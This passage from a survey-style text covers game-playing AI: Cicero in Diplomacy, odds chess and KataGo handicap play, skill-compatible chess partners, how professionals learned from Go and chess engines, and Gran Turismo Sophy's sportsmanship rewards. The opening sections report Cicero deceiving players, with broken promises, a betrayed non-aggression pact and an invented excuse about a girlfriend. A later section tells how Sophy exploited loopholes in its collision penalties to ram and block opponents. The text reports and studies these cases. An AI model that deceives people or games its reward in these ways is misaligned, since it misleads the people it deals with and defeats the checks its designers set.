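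*AI Deception* (2023), a survey of deceptive behaviour by AI systems, disputes the claim that Cicero was honest, using examples from its games. In one game, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised England that it would help defend the North Sea, and told Germany once England was convinced. In another, it attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement, and explained that it had expected Russia to attack first. After a ten-minute technical failure, it told a player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

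The survey defines deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth. By that definition, the promise to England is deceptive whether or not it matched Cicero's intent at the time. The girlfriend message is different because Cicero's planning did not involve phone calls or girlfriends. The language model most likely produced the kind of excuse that people give in such chats. A penalty for departing from human play keeps an agent close to what people do, including behavior that other people resent.

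The survey's examples prove that Cicero sometimes misled people, but not how often. Wongkamjan and colleagues estimated the frequency with a program that compared the moves players promised with the moves they made. It flagged broken commitments in 0.76% of Cicero's messages to people and 1.5% of people's messages to each other. These rates are rough, because only about half of the flagged messages in a test sample were real violations.

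The program also missed broken alliances and deceptions that developed over a long conversation, such as the one against England, so the two findings are compatible. Cicero may have broken fewer promises about specific moves than people did, as its design encouraged, but still misled players about its longer-term loyalties.

One way to prevent such betrayals is to change the rules. *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* describes Diplomacy agents that negotiate joint plans as binding contracts. Agreements are then reliable even if the agents are not honest, but only where something can enforce the contracts.

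Players in Wongkamjan and colleagues' games marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. These suspicions are poor evidence of actual lying, since players detected only five of the 45 lies that people told each other. Players also lied more to Cicero, in about 5% of their messages to it compared with 2% of their messages to other people. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that this was because players expected Cicero not to hold a grudge. An anchor policy learned from games between people would therefore tend to underestimate how often people deceive a program that they recognise.

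## Playing to a human opponent's weaknesses

Human-regularised agents stay close to human play partly so that people can work with them. Developers can also use knowledge of human play for *exploitation*, which means departing from equilibrium play to profit from a particular opponent's errors. The risk is that the opponent will punish the departure.

Consider again the rock-paper-scissors player who chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Against this player, an even mix of all three earns 0 on average and always playing paper earns 0.25 per round. But if the opponent notices and switches to scissors, always playing paper loses every round. There are compromises between the two:

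| Rock | Paper | Scissors | Average gain against this player | Average result against the worst opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 33% | 33% | 0 | 0 |
| 27% | 47% | 27% | 0.05 | −0.20 |
| 33% | 53% | 13% | 0.10 | −0.20 |
| 33% | 67% | 0% | 0.17 | −0.33 |
| 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.25 | −1 |

The strategy in the second row mixes the two simple ones, playing paper in 20% of rounds and the even mix in the rest. The strategy in the third row has the same risk but gains twice as much, because its extra paper replaces only scissors, which loses to rock.

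A strategy is *ε-safe* if its average result is never more than ε below the value of the game, whoever the opponent is. The second and third rows are ε-safe for ε = 0.2. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) describes one way to find a good compromise, the *restricted Nash response*. The player assumes that the opponent follows the model with probability p and otherwise plays the most damaging reply. In this example, the restricted Nash response is the even mix if p is below 2/3, the fourth row if p is between 2/3 and 8/9, and always paper if p is higher.

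*Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) defines *safe exploitation* as trying to profit from an opponent's errors while still guaranteeing at least the value of the game. According to *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026), Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm studied this in 2015 for repeated games, using a safety allowance that depends on the history of the match. If rock-paper-scissors had a fourth throw that lost to everything, the player would gain a point whenever the opponent used it, and could later risk that point on exploitation without falling below 0 overall. Ordinary rock-paper-scissors provides no such allowance, because choosing evenly at random among the three throws averages 0 against every opponent, and lucky wins do not count.

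### Starting a piece down

In *odds chess*, the stronger side starts without a piece, such as a knight in knight odds or the queen in queen odds. Like KataGo against Shin Jin-seo, an engine giving queen odds would almost certainly lose to perfect play whatever it did, so it loses nothing by gambling on human mistakes.

Ordinary engines are bad at exploiting human weaknesses because they choose moves on the assumption that the opponent will reply well. Suppose an engine is a knight down and can either exchange queens or start a risky attack. Against an opponent as strong as itself, the exchange would save the game 4% of the time and the attack only 2%, because such an opponent nearly always finds the defence. The engine therefore exchanges queens, even if its human opponent would miss the defence one time in five and the attack would have worked 20% of the time. According to *Search-contempt*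 (Joshi, 2025), the top engines before 2023 could not consistently beat players rated above 2000 in odds chess.

The developers of Leela first addressed this with a setting called *contempt*. Leela's network normally estimates the chances of a win, draw and loss between equal players, and contempt adjusts these estimates for a gap in strength. For LeelaKnightOdds, a program that people can play on Lichess, Lc0, the project behind Leela, set Leela's rating at 3300 and the person's at 2800. By the standard rating formula, a 500-point advantage gives an expected score of 95% from an even position. The adjustment is larger in complicated positions, where a weaker player has more chances to make mistakes, so Leela exchanges pieces less readily.

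Contempt describes the opponent with a single number, which does not show what mistakes that opponent tends to make. It also can't correct a network that misjudges unfamiliar positions. Lc0's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* reports that Leela's play deteriorated quickly as more pieces were missing. Without its bishops, Leela neglected pawn weaknesses as though the bishops still covered them.

### Training against imitation humans

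Leela's developers then trained networks specifically for odds chess. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, and Kolby Mcgowan, another developer who joined the same discussion, describe the process:

1. The developers start with a strong Leela network, because training one from scratch would take millions of games.
2. A version of Leela plays between 100,000 and 500,000 games with a piece missing against networks that imitate people. The team first used existing imitators, including Maia 1900 and Maia 2200, and later built its own.
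3. The developers train the network on these games. The two sides never swap colours, so the network learns odds play for one colour and human-like play for the other.

The reward still depends only on the result, but the value estimate now predicts how a game will end against an opponent who plays like a human. A trap that people often fall into gets a high value even if a perfect opponent would avoid it. During a game, Leela searches with its own network and does not use Maia.

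LeelaKnightOdds and its queen-odds counterpart, LeelaQueenOdds, both first used ordinary Leela networks with contempt, then switched to networks trained this way. Kaufman says the specialised networks were much stronger than contempt alone. Some of the gain may have come from practice at playing with missing pieces. To separate the two effects, the developers would need to compare these networks with one trained on odds games between equally strong engines.

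Kaufman mostly tests new networks against human imitators too. A network could do well in these tests by exploiting errors that the imitators make and people don't, so games with real people are an important check. In December 2025, a new network for LeelaQueenOdds gained about 50 rating points against other programs, and early results against people suggested a similar gain.

### A search that keeps its traps

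More computing power could make Leela worse at odds chess. As its search ran longer, it found better replies for the opponent and eventually rejected traps that a person would have fallen into. The developers therefore limited the search to about 800 positions per move at queen odds.

Joshi's method, *search-contempt*, removes this problem by limiting the search for the opponent's replies. Once the search has visited a position on the opponent's turn a set number of times, it freezes the share of visits that each reply receives. Suppose the limit is ten visits, and six have gone to a tempting capture that loses and four to the correct defence. An ordinary search would soon send nearly all further visits to the defence, and the trap's value would fall towards −1. With search-contempt, 60% of visits still go to the capture, so the trap keeps a value of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2.

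Joshi compared the two searches at queen odds against a fixed opponent:

| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

Search-contempt also gained Leela's odds programs about 150 rating points against people online, enough to raise an expected score from 50% to about 70%. But a search that assumes weak replies can miss strong ones. Mcgowan says the team now splits the search so that one part looks for the opponent's best replies, which prevents most blunders, while the other keeps looking for traps.

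### Results against people

In 2024, Leela's specialised knight-odds network played 18 games on Lichess against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, with 15 minutes per player plus 10 seconds per move. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) reports that Leela won 14 games, drew 2 and lost 2. The best earlier result was by another engine, Komodo Dragon, which won 3 games, drew 8 and lost 10 in three knight-odds matches against grandmasters. Leela therefore scored 83% and Komodo 33%. The Lenderman match was unofficial and involved only one grandmaster, but the difference is too large to dismiss as luck.

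Lc0 puts LeelaKnightOdds at or above the level of a strong grandmaster. LeelaQueenOdds performs at a rating of 2000 to 2700, depending on the time control. Leela moves quickly at any time control, so a slower game mainly gives the person more time to look for traps. Kaufman, who was 78 in December 2025, generally lost to LeelaQueenOdds in blitz and won in slower games. Another player in the discussion had won about 20% of some 1,400 games, many of them at very fast time controls.

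By then, Leela's odds programs had played a million games on Lichess, including 698,000 at queen odds. The sample is large, but people chose when to play and when to stop. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, an analysis of games with a range of missing pieces, suggests that the win rates may overstate Leela's strength, because people who start winning may stop or choose a harder challenge, and some may copy Leela's fast pace and play worse than usual. A commenter adds that people may resign early because the games are unrated and Leela always accepts a rematch. One user played more than a thousand games, enough to distort the results for an entire rating group.

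People can also learn to beat Leela. One player in the same discussion, with a blitz rating of about 2470, lost the first few queen-odds games but was winning more than half after about 70 games at 5 minutes plus 3 seconds per move. Leela's traps work less well once a player learns to expect them, and its network does not adapt in response.

### How KataGo learns to give a handicap

KataGo's creator, David Wu, took a different approach to handicap games in Go. Wu, writing on a Go forum as lightvector (2020, *KataGo new run*), explains that a small part of KataGo's self-play pits a version with a lot of search against one with little. The stronger version starts at a disadvantage, such as extra stones for the opponent. The network receives an extra input indicating which side it is playing.

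Over many games, the network learns that complicated positions favour the side with more search. Both sides always try to win, so the network plays aggressively when it has more search and keeps the game solid and simple when it has less. In a real handicap game, KataGo searches as usual but sets the input to "stronger side" for its own moves and "weaker side" for the opponent's. It then favours positions from which a strong player would beat a weak one, even if those positions would be bad against an equal opponent.

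This changed how KataGo opens handicap games. It used to start by invading all four corners at a standard point. Wu suggests it stopped because these invasions settle the corners too quickly and make the game easy for the weaker side.

KataGo learned this without human games or human imitators, unlike Leela's odds networks. It trained against a copy of itself with less search, which Wu still expected to be stronger than most strong amateurs. That copy may make mistakes in different positions than a person would, as weakened chess engines do.

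### The match against Shin Jin-seo

Shin Jin-seo had a two-stone handicap when he beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026. He played Black and in effect got two moves before White's first, and White's komi was half a point instead of the usual 7.5. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* does not mention the handicap in its headline or opening, and it calls Shin the first human to defeat KataGo. Kellin Pelrine had already beaten KataGo without a handicap by using the ring attack.

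Even with two stones, few people expected Shin to win. Nate Morse, a Go teacher interviewed about the match in Frank Lantz's *go lives*, says that another strong program, FineArt, wins about 90% of its casual two-stone games against professionals. If Shin had a 10% chance in each game, he would win at least two out of three only about 3% of the time. His chances were probably better than that, since he is the world's strongest player and had five hours per game, while the FineArt games allow about a minute per move.

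It is unclear whether KataGo used its handicap training. Morse says some of the handicap features "were tuned down a little bit". The sponsors plan to make KataGo stronger next year, and Morse guesses this could mean turning on handicap mode and letting KataGo compute during its opponent's turns. These remarks suggest that the mode was off or weakened, but KataGo's first move in the first game was so unusual that Morse believed at the time that the mode was on.

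That move may have helped KataGo regardless of the setting. According to Morse, Shin took it as a sign that KataGo was trying to exploit him, so he played too defensively and then overcompensated by starting a fight in the centre. 이 (2026) reports in *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽* that he resigned after 245 moves.

In the second game, a long, complicated corner sequence in the opening left KataGo less room to catch up. Shin had memorised it from studying KataGo's own answers. Morse thinks KataGo went along with it because the fight would be very hard for someone seeing it for the first time. If so, KataGo was relying on a wrong model of its opponent. Shin played the sequence perfectly, survived a difficult middle game and won by 4.5 points, according to 羊城晚报.

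Shin avoided early fights in the third game and won by 11.5 points, so he lost only 7 of the 18.5 points he started with. This doesn't mean he would have come close in an even game, because he was protecting a lead, and a program that is behind may play risky moves that lose more points.

Shin had the better model of his opponent in these two games. He knew that KataGo was most dangerous in complicated fights, and he had studied its preferred moves for years. KataGo's only information about Shin was his moves on the board. A match with handicap mode fully on would be a better test of Wu's method, although the mode still models a weaker copy of KataGo rather than Shin.

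### Using the same model to help or to win

LeelaQueenOdds learned in much the same way as the human-aware agent in Overcooked. Both practised with a program that imitates people and learned what earned the most reward with that partner or against that opponent. Predicting where a person will walk helps the Overcooked agent stay out of the way, which benefits both players because they share the reward. In chess the rewards are opposed, and Leela can use predictions of what a person will overlook to set a trap. Maia's developers wanted a more human opponent for amateurs, but their networks were equally useful for training a program to beat people.

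The odds networks learned from imitators of average play at a given level, so they exploit mistakes that are common among many players. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that Leela could also study one person's past games to predict their likely mistakes. A coach could use a personal model, such as those Maia4All builds, to choose exercises for the player, and an opponent could use it to choose an opening the player handles badly.

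## Whether people can follow and learn from the machine's play

Chess players who copy an engine's recommended move often can't follow it up. The move is best for a player who, like the engine, will find the moves that must follow it. In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) call a program *skill-compatible* if it plays strongly and leaves positions that a much weaker player could take over and continue.

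Self-play does not reward moves that a person could follow up, because the program always makes its own next move. It doesn't reward play that people can learn from either. Being able to continue a game is separate from learning from it, since a student may learn a lot from a game they could never have continued, and a weak player may carry on comfortably from a program's moves without learning anything.

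### Sharing a game of chess

Hamade and colleagues tested skill-compatibility in two versions of chess in which each side is a team of one strong and one weak player. The weak player was usually Maia 1100, which imitates players stronger than about 20% of those on Lichess.

In the first version, a coin flip before each move decides whether the strong or the weak partner makes it, and the two can't consult. The second, *hand and brain*, is already popular with human players. The strong partner names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the weak partner chooses a move with a piece of that type. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura has said that when he names the piece for a weaker partner, he often aims for a move that suits the partner better than the best one.

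For example, suppose the strong partner can name the knight or the bishop. The best knight move wins 90% of the time and any other knight move wins 40%, but the weak partner finds the best one only 30% of the time. Naming the knight wins 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 40% = 55% of the time. If every bishop move wins 65%, the bishop is the better choice. An ordinary engine compares 90% with 65% and names the knight, which would be right only if the partner found the best knight move more than half the time.

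The researchers built three programs for the strong role:

- The *tree agent* is Maia with a search added. It looks ahead using Maia's move probabilities and value estimates, so it plans as though everyone played like an amateur.
- The *expector* uses models of the other players to compute averages like the one above. In the coin-flip game, it considers the four equally likely combinations of who will make the next two moves, and picks the move with the highest average chance of winning.
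- The *attuned agent* is Leela after further training on 10,000 games between teams of Leela and Maia.

Each program then partnered Maia against a team of Leela and another copy of Maia. The table gives the share of points each program's team won, with a draw counting as half a win. The last column shows how each program did alone against Leela in ordinary chess.

| Strong partner | Coin-flip game | Hand and brain | Ordinary chess |
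|---|---|---|---|
| Tree agent | 56.5% | 60% | 0.5% |
| Expector | 66.5% | about 56% | 14% |
| Attuned agent, coin-flip version | 55% | – | 12.5% |
| Attuned agent, hand-and-brain version | – | about 55% | 4.5% |
| Maia | 7.5% | 27.5% | 0% |

All three programs were better partners for Maia than Leela was, although Leela beat them easily in ordinary chess. Their weakness does not explain this, because Maia itself, the weakest and most similar partner, did badly in the strong role.

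One variant of the attuned agent, trained only on Leela's moves from the team games and not on Maia's, shows a direct trade-off. It scored 36.5% against Leela in ordinary chess, almost three times the standard version's score, but only 52% in the coin-flip game.

### Helping a partner or tricking an opponent

These teams could win because their own Maia played better or because the opposing Maia played worse. To find out which, Hamade and colleagues measured how much each move reduced a team's chance of winning. In the expector's coin-flip games, the expector lost 1.37 percentage points per move and Leela lost 1.16. But the expector's partner lost 3.37 points per move, compared with 4.21 for Leela's partner.

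The researchers then built two limited versions of the expector, and both beat Leela. The first looked only at the opponents' next move, so it could set traps but could not plan for its partner. It scored 62.5%. The second assumed that Leela would always make the opponents' next move, so it expected no gain from traps and planned only to help its partner. It scored 57%. Tricking the opposing Maia was therefore worth more than helping the partner Maia.

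This makes the 66.5% weaker evidence of good teamwork. A person who takes over from a program benefits little from its traps if the opponent is too strong to fall for them, so the 57% is a better measure of how much the program's planning helps its partner.

In hand and brain, the tree agent scored highest even though it made its partner's moves slightly worse. On average, Maia's moves lost 0.22 points more than the moves it would have chosen freely. But when the tree agent steered Maia to its target move, the opponents lost an average of 4.8 points on their next move, compared with 3.8 after Leela did the same. Only the expector improved its partner's moves, by 0.3 points.

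### When the partner changes

The programs had been designed for Maia 1100. When the researchers used Maia 1900 as the weak player instead, the expector's score in the coin-flip game fell from 66.5% to 53%, and the tree agent's from 56.5% to 41.5%. In hand and brain, the attuned agent's score fell to 37.5%. Programs designed for Maia 1900 did better after the opposite change, beating Leela's team in every test with Maia 1100 and scoring 51% to 57%. Hamade and colleagues suggest that programs designed for the weaker player take more risks to set traps, which backfire when a stronger player avoids them.

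The expector was also effective when paired with models of 23 individual Lichess players, even though it planned with the general Maia network closest to each player's rating. Its median score was 53.3%, and it was clearly ahead with 18 of the 23. It failed with a weakened Stockfish about as strong as Maia 1100, scoring 44%. Compatibility therefore depends on what kind of mistakes the partner makes as well as how many.

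All of these partners were programs, and Hamade and colleagues say the next step is to test with people. People may adjust to a strong partner, as they did in the Overcooked experiments, whereas Maia plays the same way with every partner. A person can also get tired or lose track of a plan that someone else started.

### Professional Go since AlphaGo

People who study a program's games have more time than a partner who must make the next move. In the second game of AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol, the program's 37th move surprised Lee and the commentators. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, AlphaGo had estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a person would play it. Professionals have since had years to work out which of AlphaGo's strange moves they can use.

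*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021, all from the first 60 moves of a game. For each position, the researchers used KataGo to estimate the chance of winning after the player's move and after KataGo's preferred move. The smaller the gap, the higher the move scored on their quality index. Quality changed little for 66 years, then rose clearly after superhuman programs arrived in 2016 and 2017.

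The researchers also looked for the first move in each game that produced a sequence not found in any earlier game. This move should come later as the record grows, because players have already tried more sequences. After 2016, it began to come earlier.

These new moves also became much better. Before superhuman programs, they scored on average 0.61 points lower on the index than other moves. Afterwards, new moves improved by 1.12 points and other moves by 0.60, so the gap shrank to 0.09.

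### Did they just memorise the answers?

Players could have achieved some of this improvement by memorising KataGo's moves. Shin and colleagues give several reasons to think memorisation isn't the whole explanation. About 60% of the human moves differed from KataGo's first choice, and the quality of these moves rose too. Moves 21 to 50 improved, although by move 21, 99% of games no longer match any recorded sequence. Players also replied better when their opponent had just departed from KataGo's preferred line, where they could no longer have followed a memorised sequence.

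These tests rule out memorising whole openings as the only cause. They are less able to rule out memorising local patterns, since the same corner sequence can come up in many games that differ elsewhere on the board. But even using memorised patterns would take some judgement, because knowing when a pattern fits the rest of the position is a large part of skill at Go.

The timing alone can't prove that the programs caused the improvement, but *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment that provides better evidence. Go players in the Korean army had no access to the new programs and did not improve significantly, while players with access did. Army life differs from civilian life in other ways, but this comparison makes it harder to attribute the improvement to a general change in how professionals play.

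The same review reports that move quality stayed fairly stable until early 2017, when a free engine based on deep learning came out. Move quality then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year, and the gain levelled off at about two points in less than two years. AlphaGo had already beaten Lee in March 2016, so players may have learned more from analysing their own positions with a program than from seeing AlphaGo's games. Shin Jin-seo studied this way to prepare for his match with KataGo.

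Younger players improved much more than older ones. In professional shogi, *AI, ageing and brain-work productivity* finds that AI narrowed the performance gap between players of the same age, perhaps because training with it partly made up for differences in talent. The findings also suggest that AI led players to retire earlier.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

A player who consults an engine sees the engine's top move but has to work out the reason for it. Some reasons may not match any idea that people have. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a chess network of grandmaster strength. They detected human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers but only 50% to 65% in deeper layers. The deeper layers may represent ideas that people lack, or may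 drop information that the network no longer needs to choose a move.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to extract such ideas and teach them to people. They used AlphaZero because it had learned chess without human games. Their method works as follows:

1. Find positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger than the other, prefer different moves. These positions are likely to involve ideas that AlphaZero learned late in training.
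2. Compare the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with lines that it rejected. At each step, the network's internal activity is a long list of numbers, z. The researchers look for a list of weights, v, with as many zeros as possible, for which the weighted sum v · z is higher along the preferred line. If one unit stays at 0.9 on the preferred line and 0.1 on the rejected ones, v can consist of that unit alone. They treat v as a concept.
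3. Collect other positions in which the same v separates the preferred line from a rejected one. These positions are examples of the concept.
4. Check that the examples can teach something. The student is an earlier version of AlphaZero that picks the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of them. It trains on some examples and takes a test on the rest. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.
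5. Keep a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games can reconstruct v more accurately than patterns from human games. This removed another 27.1% of those left.

The researchers then worked with four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each grandmaster first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

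| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

One puzzle shows what a grandmaster could learn from AlphaZero's play. A grandmaster playing White moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, provoking Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The extra move was not wasted, because the pawn's advance weakened the cover around Black's king. Several moves later, White could give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, normally a bad trade, and come out ahead. The same sacrifice would have lost if Black's pawn had stayed where it was. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson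 and two of four afterwards.

All four grandmasters improved, but the experiment is small. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, fell on two and stayed the same on three. If rises and falls had been equally likely, at least eight of those ten changes would have been rises about 5% of the time. The two tests also used different puzzles. The researchers assigned them at random, but with only four per concept, one set could easily have been harder.

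The grandmasters may also have learned a more general habit of looking for strange moves, whatever the concept, after seeing a dozen strange solutions. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think grandmasters are less susceptible to it because they already search for unobvious ideas. To test it, they could have shown another group the solutions to unrelated AlphaZero puzzles. They did run this kind of comparison with the artificial students, which learned more from examples of the concept than from random positions.

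Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept. It is good evidence that AlphaZero found ideas that world champions had overlooked but could learn to appreciate. The experiment did not address whether the lessons made them win more games. AlphaZero's training did nothing to make these ideas teachable. The researchers had to search for them, discard nearly all the candidates, and recruit some of the few people able to understand the rest.

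### Has play become more uniform?

Go games can become more novel and more alike at the same time, so the rise in new moves does not by itself show that Go has become more varied. If every professional adopted the same unusual tenth move, their games would resemble each other more. They would also score higher for novelty, because few earlier games contain that move and the new games would leave the recorded sequences sooner.

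People choose the same moves as programs more often than they used to. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes a steep rise in this agreement since 2017, when a program similar to AlphaGo Zero became publicly available.

Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, measured the variety of openings in 118,348 games between people from 1600 to 2024. His main measure is the effective number of openings, which accounts for how often players use each one. Two equally common openings count as 2, but if players choose one of them 90% of the time, the effective number is about 1.4. Over the whole period, players used 256 different pairs of first moves, but the effective number was 11.1.

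The variety of openings fell to its lowest point in 2012, four years before AlphaGo beat Lee, so superhuman programs did not cause the decline. Their arrival at first brought a moderate rise in variety. The mix of openings changed sharply in 2018, but the pace of change soon returned to its earlier level.

Two moves are a small part of a game that often lasts more than 200. Beheim also traced how openings branched over the first seven moves. In one popular family, the players start in neighbouring corners, each on the point four lines in from both edges. The number of common continuations grew greatly in the internet era, then shrank after 2016. Players can therefore keep a similar range of first moves while narrowing what they do next.

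In chess, *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024) found that the variety of openings on an online platform fell as players gained experience with AI feedback (correlation −0.59). A player benefits from replacing a poor opening with a better one, but the platform loses variety if the feedback leads everyone to the same few openings. Changing fashions in openings could also explain part of the correlation, since both variety and experience with feedback changed over time.

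Professional Go has also become more like computer Go in a less obvious way. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, studied professional games from 1980 to 2026, about 150 from each four-year period. They measured *tension*, which is high when the fates of many groups and open areas depend on each other. To calculate it, they placed an extra stone on a random empty point, used KataGo to estimate how control of the board would change, and repeated this to see which areas were affected together.

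Tension in professional games rose over the period, moving closer to the level in games between strong programs. General improvement probably didn't cause the rise, because among amateurs tension falls as players get stronger. Cerioli and colleagues take the rise as evidence that professionals learned from AI to leave more of the board unsettled. But it began around 2008, when Go programs were still far weaker than professionals, so AlphaGo can't have started it. AlphaGo may have accelerated it, since tension peaked between 2016 and 2019 and has stayed high.

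Professionals have learned to reach positions more like those in computer games, but they still play them less accurately than programs do. Cerioli and colleagues counted moves that lost at least three points while either side could still win. In games since 2016, professionals made almost no such errors in the first 40 moves, but their error rate rose to between 5% and 10% in the middle of the game and approached 15% near the end. The rate for programs in computer tournaments stayed low throughout. Fatigue and time pressure may explain part of the difference.

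*Mixture of Masters* reports a survey of chess experts in which 60% agreed that heavy reliance on AI had made players' styles more alike. These are opinions, and older players may remember the past as more colourful than it was. All respondents agreed that surprise and variability still matter when people play each other, for both psychological and practical reasons.

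## Fair play and enjoyment as part of the reward

People usually want more from a game than the right result. In a racing game, software can check whether a car left the track, but human judges have to decide whether a driver was to blame for a crash, and only the players know whether they enjoyed the race. A reward based only on the outcome covers at most the rules that software can check, because breaking them can make a player lose. It leaves out the loser's experience and any unfair driving that goes unpunished.

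### Why sportsmanship is hard to specify

Sony AI built Gran Turismo Sophy, a racing agent for the PlayStation game Gran Turismo. In *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022) describe how they trained it to race the game's best players. They rewarded the agent for progress along the track and penalised it for leaving the track, hitting walls or losing grip. With only these rewards, it could learn to follow a fast opponent at a safe distance instead of trying to win, so they added a bonus for gaining ground on nearby cars.

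None of this covers sportsmanship. In competitive races, judges called stewards review collisions and decide who deserves a penalty. They accept a little accidental contact, but the rules are ambiguous, and their decisions depend heavily on context, such as how the contact affected each car's race. The game's data showed the agent only that two cars had touched, not who was at fault.

In racing, unlike in chess and Go, an opponent's mistake can also hurt a player who did nothing wrong. If a driver brakes too early for a corner, the driver behind may hit them and receive the penalty.

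### Too timid, then too aggressive

The developers first penalised the agent for every collision, whoever caused it. According to Sony AI's *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022), this made it too cautious. It braked around other cars and gave way when they approached. When the developers made the penalty very large as an experiment, the agent pulled over, waited for everyone to pass and then drove alone.

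The size of the collision penalty can determine whether an agent tries to pass. Suppose a clean pass is worth 10 points, staying behind is worth 0, and one attempt in five ends in a collision. If the penalty for a collision is 20 points, an attempt is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 points on average, so the agent tries to pass. If the penalty is 100 points, an attempt is worth −12 points on average, so the agent stays behind.

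The developers then tried to penalise only collisions that the agent had caused. They had too few labelled collisions to train a classifier to assign blame, so they wrote rules based on their data and on conversations with stewards. In every version, the agent found loopholes that let it hit other cars without a penalty. Just over a week before its first public event, it raced some of the best drivers at Polyphony Digital, the studio that made the game. It pushed cars out of the way and blocked so aggressively that the developers were told it would be disqualified from a real event.

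In the remaining week, they settled on a combination of penalties:

- a small penalty for any collision, regardless of fault
- a penalty for hitting a car from behind, proportional to the square of the difference in speed, so that twice the difference costs four times as much
- on one very fast track, an extra penalty for collisions that were probably the agent's fault, such as sideswiping a car on a straight

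The first penalty closed the loopholes, and the others punished clear offences without making the agent avoid all contact. The reward still used only rough approximations of blame. When Wurman and colleagues removed parts of these penalties in later tests, the agent became notably more aggressive. Stewards and test drivers judged the altered versions much too unsportsmanlike.

By then the agent also drove better in traffic, which Sony AI gives as one reason the general penalty no longer made it timid. In the example above, if better driving cut the risk of collision to one in twenty, an attempt would be worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5 points even with the large penalty.

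### Training opponents

The other reason was a better choice of training opponents. Copies of the agent all brake at nearly the same point, so self-play did not prepare it for a person who brakes a fraction of a second earlier. Wurman and colleagues therefore trained it against a mixture of earlier agents and the game's slower, built-in drivers.

To test how much the choice of opponents mattered, the developers trained five agents against each of three groups of opponents and raced them against the finished agent. Agents trained only against the built-in drivers scored moderately and caused many collisions. Agents trained against aggressive opponents learned to keep away from other cars and were uncompetitive. Agents trained against a mixture of opponents had the best scores and the fewest questionable collisions. The same reward can therefore produce reckless, timid or reasonable driving,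 depending on the opponents used in training.

The agent also needs a particular kind of opponent to learn some skills. A car can gain speed by following closely behind another on a straight and then pulling out to pass. If the car in front always keeps right in training, the agent learns to pass only on the left, and a person can block it by driving on the left. A retired competitive driver helped the researchers identify situations like this, and they had the agent practise many variations of each.

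### The races in 2021 and the agent since

In July 2021, four copies of the agent raced as a team against four of the world's best Gran Turismo drivers, all from Japan. The human team won 86 to 70. The agents committed two collision offences and received a warning, while the humans committed one offence.

The researchers then enlarged the network, improved the training and the mixture of opponents, and made small changes to the inputs and rewards. The agents won the rematch in October by 104 to 52. In the final race, which had the most incidents, they received two penalties for excessive contact, while the human drivers received one penalty and two warnings. These counts are too small to compare the agents' fairness with people's, but the agents won without the behaviour that had nearly disqualified them. Because the researchers made several changes at once, the two scores don't show which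 change mattered most.

The agent has since become a regular opponent in Gran Turismo 7. Sony AI (2025) says it retrained the agent to show more sportsmanship and give players of all levels an enjoyable race, and released it worldwide in 2023. Version 2.1, from March 2025, lets players choose the agent's car and how fast its tyres wear. Gran Turismo's *Real Racing Is Here!* (2025) announces version 3.0 as the opponent in a paid set of 50 races, including 24-hour events. Neither announcement includes data on how much players enjoy racing the agent.

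### Asking a language model for a sportsmanlike reward

Writing the original reward took expert work. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, tried to replace much of it with an instruction in plain English: win races while obeying the rules and "maintaining good sportsmanship". Their system repeats the following steps four times:

1. A language model writes ten candidate reward functions as computer code.
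2. A filter keeps the five that best fit earlier judgements of good and bad driving, and the system trains an agent with each.
3. A second model compares the agents in pairs, using driving data and video, and picks the best.
4. A person watches that agent and writes comments, which guide the next set of reward functions.

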